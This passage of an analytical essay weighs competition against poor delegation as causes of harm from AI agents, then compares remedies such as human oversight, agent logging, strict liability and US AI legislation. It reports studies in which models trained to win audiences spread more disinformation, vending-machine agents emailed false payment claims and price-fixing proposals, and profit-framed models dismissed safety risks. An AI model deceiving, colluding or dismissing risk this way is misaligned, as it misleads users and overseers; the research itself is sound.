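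The comparison has a confound, because an agent that acts for everyone differs from a team in two ways. It favours no user, and it sees every request at once. At the clinic, the gap shrank for three of the five models when patients gave all their details in a single call, so information matters. But it is not the only factor, since in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed when details arrived piecemeal, some agent had all the facts by the end.

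A supporter of the incentive account could also fairly say that some of the successful fixes changed the agents' goals. In the computing setting, for example, an extra agent took charge with orders to get the most value for the group. Such a leader is also easier to appoint when the users are fictional than when they are real firms with money at stake, which might refuse to let anyone rank their jobs.

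German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from real firms with real rivals. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. To reduce the risk that stations had adopted it because their local market was already changing, they relied on adoption by each brand's headquarters. In the 2020 working-paper version, they report that the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. Neither account predicts this pattern by itself, because the software did not raise margins at stations without rivals, and competing pairs saw no increase until both stations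 had handed over their pricing. The harm also doesn't fit the usual version of the incentive account, since drivers paid more because competition had weakened.

### Training models to win

Researchers can instead change the incentives by keeping the task the same and rewarding AI models for beating a competitor. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 people simulated by another AI model picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

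The trained models won more often but also misled more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. The table shows how many messages a third AI model judged to have each problem, before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
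| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful behavior increased in nine of the table's ten comparisons, as the incentive account predicts. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

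El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of short biographies. False sales claims and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. That suggests the training worked on humans too, but we can't tell from it whether the false claims persuaded them.

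Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of a bargain well. After training, its pitches won at most half a percentage point more often, but its false claims rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the method. Some of the dishonesty may be a side effect of training a small model on its own writing.

The study can't rule this out, because it compares trained models only with untrained ones. A model that learned to please an audience that rated each pitch on its own might have changed in the same way. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from competition and how much from learning to please an audience.

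Training also changes the agent that people delegate to. A shop that uses the trained model now has an agent that ignores an instruction to be truthful, which would be a control failure in a delegation game. A defender of the incentive account can reply that no shop would train its model this way unless it had customers to win from a competitor, much as Fershtman and Judd's owners would not hire aggressive managers without a rival. If so, competition explains why the shop has such an agent, and delegation explains what the agent does.

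### When an incentive is a sentence

This difficulty goes beyond training. A manager can offer a human employee a bonus without changing the employee's instructions. An AI agent doesn't need money, so its owner's incentives usually affect it through its training or instructions.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) measured the effect of adding one paragraph to AI models' instructions. Eight models reviewed company documents that contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four in successive quarters while an expert offered reassurance. Some models' instructions included the extra paragraph, which told them that their main objective was to maximise the company's profitability and asked them neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious ones.

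Over 3,600 trials, the paragraph made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74% to 61%. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their reasoning, but with the paragraph they more often used profit as a reason to dismiss it. The effect ranged from more than 15 points for two models to almost nothing for three.

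The experiment had no competitor, so it didn't test competition. The change it made can be described almost equally well as a change to an incentive or to an instruction. Either the company's desire for profit was passed on to the model, as the incentive account holds, or someone gave a vague instruction and the model filled in the rest badly, as the delegation account holds. In a follow-up, So found that telling models to use "sound business judgment" had about as large an effect as telling them to pursue profit, while a safety objective had almost none. This slightly supports the delegation account, since a company could write that phrase with no rival in mind.

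### Rivals without special training

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of training by using ordinary models. Their simulation usually had four AI agents, each running a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. The agents could see each other's prices and email each other. The researchers told them to run their businesses profitably and did not mention lying or price-fixing.

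Of 2,583 emails between agents, 12.6% contained a false claim, a manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulated years. The odds that an agent would send one back were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one. So far, this looks like what El and Zou would expect even without the training they used.

The details are less clear. About two-thirds of the bad emails were false statements of fact, such as a claim to have made a payment that never happened. Every false claim about a payment came from an agent that could have checked its bank records, and 73% of these claims came within a simulated day of the agent reading those records. In the reasoning that Li and colleagues could examine, their main AI judge found no explicit intention to deceive behind any of the false claims, though records of reasoning are incomplete. Agents short of stock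 were noticeably more likely to send bad emails, but agents whose income was falling were not, though the data on falling income were thin.

Many of these emails could therefore come from agents that were confused about their own records and would have been confused with or without rivals, which would be a failure of delegation. The proposals to fix prices, about a fifth of the bad emails, fit the incentive account much better. Li and colleagues also had each model run a business alone, but they compared only profit, which averaged $1,447 with rivals and $3,076 without. They couldn't compare the emails, because an agent running a business alone has no rivals to email.

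Competition does not always reward bad behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for points by choosing content, some of it harmful. The three that chose the least harmful content took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices, but penalties did not stop the agents from making them. Pressure to win is a poor explanation for choices that lowered the agents' scores. The agents were bad at the game, and whoever entered them in it made a mistake by doing so.

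### People in a race

People can race without delegating anything. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants as competing companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, which would wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

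The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. If both always take the risk, they can expect about 7 each. But a player who takes the risk once against a safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99. Each player therefore has a strong reason to take the risk, even though both end up much worse off if neither stops.

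The researchers recorded a prediction beforehand that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. A separate measure of how much people like to gamble also didn't predict who would take risks. These results count against a simple version of the incentive account, in which people respond smoothly to the size of a penalty.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, they found that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with a rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80% to 90%. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the weaker team takes more risks if each team knows only its own capability. But the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed,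 so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Delegation can't explain these results, because there were no AI systems and the players understood and controlled their own moves. But every player had a rival, so the experiment shows only how people behave in a race. To find out how much of that behavior the race caused, we would need a comparison group developing the same technology without rivals.

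### An experiment that changes both causes

A test of both accounts needs at least four groups: good and poor delegation, each with and without strong competition. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether poor delegation does more damage when competition is strong. The closest study so far is *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), which varied whether AI agents competed for rewards and what they knew about their options. It found that the effect of each depended on the other.

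The easiest improvement would be to extend the die-roll study to include a small race to the bottom. Suppose two players with the same ten rolls compete for a prize of 70 cents, which they split if they tie. If both are honest, they earn 35 cents each, the same as they would without competing. If only one cheats, that player takes all 70. If both report only sixes, they tie and earn 35 cents each again.

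Half the competing players would write rules for a program, and half would choose examples for it to learn from. (The dial would be a poor choice, because at 15% honesty has little room to fall.) Two more groups would do the same for ordinary pay, where earlier results suggest that about 75% and 50% would be honest. These invented results show how the competing groups could separate the possibilities:

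| Honest when writing rules | Honest when choosing examples | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | Competition makes no difference |
| 55% | 30% | Competition does the same damage with either program |
| 70% | 15% | Competition does most damage when instructions are vague |
| 30% | 30% | Under competition, the program hardly matters |

An extra screen could address the confound about guilt by showing some participants, before they confirm, exactly what their program is about to do, such as report a six every time. If honesty recovered, the problem would have been the vague instruction rather than the handover to a machine.

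Someone is always to blame for cheating at dice, however, so a test of harms that are nobody's fault needs a different task. Researchers could combine the two comparisons of furniture makers. Each participant would run a firm with the same AI buying agent. The markets would differ in how well people could check and cancel the agent's orders, and in whether firms had to bid against each other for timber. Researchers would then add up the money firms wasted and the losses they caused to others.

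Researchers would have to assign whole markets to these conditions, because one firm's panic changes the price for everyone. A hundred people in markets of five would provide only 20 independent results. Finding out whether two causes interact also takes about four times as many markets as finding an average effect of the same size. This could be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to run each of 74 scenarios just once with a separate Opus 5 agent for every user.

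Participants who have to bid would probably write more aggressive instructions, which would mix the two causes again. Köbis and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving human agents the instructions that people had written for machines, and giving machines the instructions written for humans. Researchers could likewise rerun the calm markets with instructions from the competitive ones, and vice versa. If the harm then appeared in the calm markets instead, competition would be causing it by changing how people delegate. If the harm still appeared in the competitive markets, bidding would be harmful whatever people wrote.

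The researchers should also run some markets in which firms choose their own safeguards. If the experiment fixes the safeguards in advance, competing firms can't drop them, so competition could look less harmful than it is.

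## Which account leads to better remedies?

A correct account of what caused a harm may still offer little help in preventing the next one. Everyone might agree that rivalry between two states caused a war and not know how to end the rivalry, while a confusing screen that played only a small part in an accident is easy to replace. We can compare the two accounts' remedies by asking whether there is evidence that they work, whether one firm or government can adopt them alone, whether they last when rivals don't adopt them, and what they cost.

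### A person in charge

The delegation account's best-known remedy is human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. These requirements closely match comprehension and control, two of Critch and Krueger's three abilities. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

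High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and those in products such as medical devices. The Act does not list buying timber or trading shares as high-risk, and it excludes military systems. Article 14 would therefore not apply to the furniture makers' panic, the flash crash or the submarine example.

It doesn't apply to anyone else yet. The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight and record-keeping among the obligations affected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the final amendments were in force by late July 2026 and moved the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The date for AI systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement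 on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, also called the change a step "towards a more competitive European Union". Competition between countries seems to have helped delay a rule about delegation before any company had to follow it.

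When the rule does apply, overseers may struggle to do what it expects of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task like checking luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone overseeing an AI system that rarely fails is also looking for something rare.

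Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists dropped from about 80% to 20%.

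*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination helped where people were better than the AI at the task and hurt where the AI was better. For example, a head of purchasing who has heard that a sawmill is about to go bankrupt can improve on her AI agent's order, but she will rarely improve on its arithmetic. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about whether a person would stop a rare disaster.

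Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. The policies can also shift blame to the overseer, as Elish warned. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm.

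Oversight can also become a formality when speed saves money. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the American health insurer's software picked out claims to refuse and its doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the software helped it pay doctors faster. If the report is right, having a human in charge of every decision provided almost no oversight.

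Careful checking is expensive. If a buying agent places 1,000 orders a day and each takes two minutes to check, the firm needs more than four full-time staff. Requiring approval for only the 20 largest orders would reduce the work to 40 minutes a day for one person. A firm can adopt such a threshold on its own, and it will probably keep it where an hour's delay does little harm. Where the fastest buyer gets the best wood, the firm may drop the threshold, as boards dropped check-ins in Critch's scenario. Some improvements, such as naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents, avoid this problem because they require so little.

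### Whose agent did it?

Firms can't see the oversight inside other firms. A sawmill that receives fifty orders in a minute can't tell whether they come from fifty worried customers or from one agent that has split up its purchase. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues considered three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers that show which agent is acting, monitoring while it acts, and logs to examine afterwards.

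Financial markets already use versions of all three. After the flash crash, US regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. In 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted identification numbers for large traders, and in 2012 it ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of orders across the country's share and options markets. Brokers began sending data to it only in 2020. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order. These records make it easier to reconstruct a crash, but there is little evidence that they prevent crashes.

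A firm can keep logs on its own, and has good reason to, since it will want to know why its warehouse is full. But sawmills learn almost nothing from one labelled agent among a thousand anonymous ones, so identification helps only once a marketplace or a government requires every agent to carry a label. After that, identification should survive competition fairly well, because a label doesn't slow an agent down.

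The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A rival that could read the logs would learn how a firm bargains, and a government that could trace every agent would learn a lot about the people who use them. Regulators could limit this by keeping the link between an agent and its principal secret unless something goes wrong. The AI Act's requirements are modest. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties face the same delay as Article 14.

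### What people should not delegate

People can keep some decisions for themselves instead of supervising a machine that makes them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organization could get around this rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

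Other limits apply only when a market moves too fast. The flash crash, in which a pause stopped the E-mini's fall, led US regulators to introduce pauses for individual shares too. These pauses bind every trader at once, so no firm loses business by obeying them. But they don't always work well. On the morning of 24 August 2015, they halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, and traders had trouble valuing funds while some of those shares, or the funds themselves, weren't trading. This fits Critch and Krueger's warning about stopping some connected systems but not others.

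States can also agree on limits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the version of the Flash War in which machines retaliate automatically, but not the version in which humans act on a false warning, or the submarine example, where humans already decide. Neither side can check that the other is complying.

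Any limit on delegation also means losing whatever the machine would have done better. A rule that reserved diagnosis for doctors would have spared the rural patients in Matthias's example the cancer program's false alarms, but it would also have left them without a diagnosis.

### Making firms pay without proving fault

The incentive account suggests changing what a firm stands to lose. A small example with invented numbers shows how strict liability, which applies even to careful firms, does this. Suppose a furniture maker's agent might cause an accident that costs other businesses £1 million, and the firm can choose how much to spend on preventing it:

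| Yearly spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected damage | Care and damage together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £20,000 | 4% | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| £50,000 | 2% | £20,000 | £70,000 |

If other businesses bear the damage, the firm does best by spending nothing. If it has to pay for the damage, it does best by spending £20,000. This is also the best choice for everyone together, because spending another £30,000 would prevent only £20,000 more damage.

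A negligence rule could produce the same level of care. If courts treated spending £20,000 as reasonable care, the firm would spend it to avoid liability. But accidents would still happen in 4% of years, and the victims would get nothing because nobody would be at fault.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell pointed out another difference. Suppose the agent earns the firm £50,000 a year before the costs of care and damage. Under negligence, the firm spends £20,000 on care and keeps £30,000, so it uses the agent, even though the agent causes £40,000 of expected damage to others. Under strict liability, the firm would also have to pay for that damage and would lose £10,000 a year, so it keeps its human buyer. Strict liability, a remedy from the incentive account, therefore also affects the decision to delegate, without a regulator having to list which tasks are suitable.

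This works only if victims can find the firm. Spending £20,000 on care reduces the expected damage by £60,000, so it pays only if victims recover their losses in more than one accident in three, and they might not if the agents are anonymous. The same problem arises if the firm is too small to pay. A firm that would go bankrupt after paying £300,000 saves only £18,000 by being careful, which is less than the £20,000 it would spend.

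Compulsory insurance can help with small firms, because an insurer that has to pay the full amount may insist on precautions or charge careless customers more. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. For nuclear accidents, private insurance covers only part of the possible damage and governments cover the rest. Tran doubts that such arrangements would transfer easily to AI, partly because it is hard to justify using public money to underwrite private companies' risks. After a disaster that ended the market, no insurer or court would be left to make anyone pay.

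Evidence from other fields suggests that people respond to liability. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that US state laws that made it harder to sue careless drivers, and had drivers' own insurers pay instead, increased road deaths. But the developer of a learning system, unlike a driver, may not know which precautions would help.

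### When many firms cause the damage together

Strict liability works less well when a harm has many contributors. Suppose five furniture makers can each spend £20,000 a year to make their agents less prone to panic. The chance of a market panic is 40% if none of them does so, and it falls by 6 percentage points for each firm that does, to 10% if all five do. A panic costs outsiders £1 million, so each firm's spending prevents £60,000 of expected damage, three times what it costs.

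If a court divides the damage equally, each firm pays £200,000 after a panic. A firm that takes care lowers its own expected bill by 6% of that, or £12,000, which is less than the £20,000 it spends on care. So no firm takes care, and the race to the bottom continues even though the firms together pay for all the damage. Each firm expects to pay £80,000 a year. If all five took care, each would expect to pay £40,000, with £20,000 going to care and £20,000 to its share of the remaining damage.

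Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is general. When people can see only a group's joint result, and the members share exactly that result, no way of dividing it gives every member enough reason to make the best effort. A court could make care worthwhile by charging each firm the full £1 million, but it would then collect £5 million for £1 million of damage, and might bankrupt firms that had been careful.

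A fault-based rule, under which only firms that skipped the precaution have to pay, does better here. A firm that is careless alone faces a 16% chance of paying the whole £1 million, or £160,000 on average. If all five are careless, each still expects to pay £80,000. Either way, spending £20,000 on the precaution is cheaper. Strict liability is therefore weakest against harms that come from many firms at once, even though it seems designed for harms that are nobody's fault.

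But a court can apply the fault rule only if it knows what care was reasonable and which firms took it, so the rule depends on standards and logs. The rule also gives the outsiders no compensation in the 10% of years when all five firms take care and a panic happens anyway. A compensation fund that every firm pays into, one of the arrangements Tran considers, would cover them.

### Standards, and what 272 experts expected

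A regulator could require each of the five firms to spend the £20,000. That would cost £100,000 and prevent £300,000 of expected damage, and no firm would fall behind by complying. The regulation of American mines and airlines is an encouraging precedent. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require, and a rule that suits this year's AI agents may be useless for next year's. Firms may also move to a country with laxer rules.

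In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much difference mitigations would make. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They gave one estimate assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and another assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

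| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. With mitigations, its estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other risks in the table. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 by severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose the risks that worried them most. For multi-agent risks, as for all the others, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more even with mitigations.

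The study can't establish that the incentive account identifies both the bigger danger and the more treatable one. Its figures are experts' judgements, not measured effects, and the average of 16.6% has a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, and they deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another better testing. They also point out that a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall.

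The categories don't line up with the two accounts either. Overreliance includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which has little to do with a buying agent. The definition of multi-agent risks mentions both incentives and the structure of the system. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the figures come partly from different people. Among the experts, 68 listed competitive dynamics as one of their fields, 111 listed overreliance, and 109 listed multi-agent risks.

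The panel did largely agree on who should act. It gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, argues that voluntary action isn't enough, much as the incentive account does. It also raises the concern that competition could weaken both groups at once, if developers under pressure persuade governments to relax the rules.

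### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Companies could agree among themselves without a regulator, which would have helped both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race. But US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, although each may decide to do so alone. Officially, the developers' pauses in 2026 were separate decisions.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

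The subscribers have a serious point, whatever the court decides. An agreement to test for longer can look the same from outside as an agreement to keep customers waiting, and German drivers paid more for petrol when pricing software weakened competition. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

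Regulators could issue guidance on which conversations between companies are legally safe, such as sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test. This would cost little and might be enough for those conversations. But customers could still sue, so guidance probably wouldn't give companies the confidence to agree on a pace of development. A law that sets the pace avoids this problem, because a company that obeys it is not conspiring with anyone. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, because US courts protect joint lobbying as a way of petitioning the government.

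### What the United States had in place by December 2026

Voluntary commitments produced the quickest results. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, whose administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

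The Accord partly solves the competition problem, since six large rivals take on the same costs at the same time. It also shows that the government can bring competitors together when they can't safely do so themselves. But none of the six is a Chinese developer, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement if it becomes expensive, much as Anthropic dropped its own commitments to pause.

Congress was considering stronger measures. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would require:

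- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for what their models unintentionally do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

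None had become law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The president's position was uncertain too. In November Trump said he didn't mind "guardrails", but later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Judging by the proposals, the choice between the two accounts seems to matter less to legislators than to theorists. The SAFE AI Act alone combines inspection, liability and a speed limit. The proposals also show that the strongest remedies were far from available, though in the meantime a company could still set a spending limit for its agent in an afternoon.

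### Remedies that need each other

The four tests give roughly these results:

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Can one firm adopt it alone? | Does it survive competition? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Weak for checking every decision | Yes | Only where delay is cheap | Staff and time |
| Identifying and logging agents | Indirect, from finance | Logs, but not identification | Mostly | Privacy |
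| Limits on delegation | Mixed, from trading pauses | Yes | Rarely, unless they bind everyone | Lost benefits of automation |
| Liability without fault | Some, from other fields | No | Yes, within a country | Insurance, and some useful products |
| Mandatory standards | Good in older industries | No | Yes, within a country | Compliance |
| Agreements between rivals | Mixed | No | Only if each can check the others | Slower progress and a risk of collusion |

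Remedies from the delegation account are mostly easier to start, while those from the incentive account are easier to sustain. A furniture maker can introduce an hour's delay tomorrow but may have to abandon it next month if its competitors don't do the same. A law imposing the delay on every firm could take years to pass, but it would remove that competitive pressure. The law also has to require something that works. Making every firm employ someone to approve orders in 1.2 seconds would do no good, even though competition wouldn't undermine the rule.

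Liability depends on this too. In the single-firm example, it works only if victims can trace at least a third of accidents, and in the five-firm example, only if a court can tell careful firms from careless ones. Both conditions require agents to have identifiers and logs. But firms have little reason to keep logs that could be used against them unless the law requires it or treats missing records as evidence of carelessness.

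Agreements between states depend even more on seeing what the other side is doing. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years while a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Inspection is probably not the only reason for the difference, since germs are easier to hide than thousands of tonnes of gas.

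*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, describes a possible inspection system for AI. Specialised chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors check how they had produced the model, and governments would track the chips to prevent secret stockpiling. This system could reveal a forbidden training run, but not whether a company had stopped supervising the agents it already used.

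Some systems may be impossible to inspect without making matters worse. If a state let its rival examine a system for finding submarines, the rival would learn either that it had nothing to fear or that its submarines were no longer safe.
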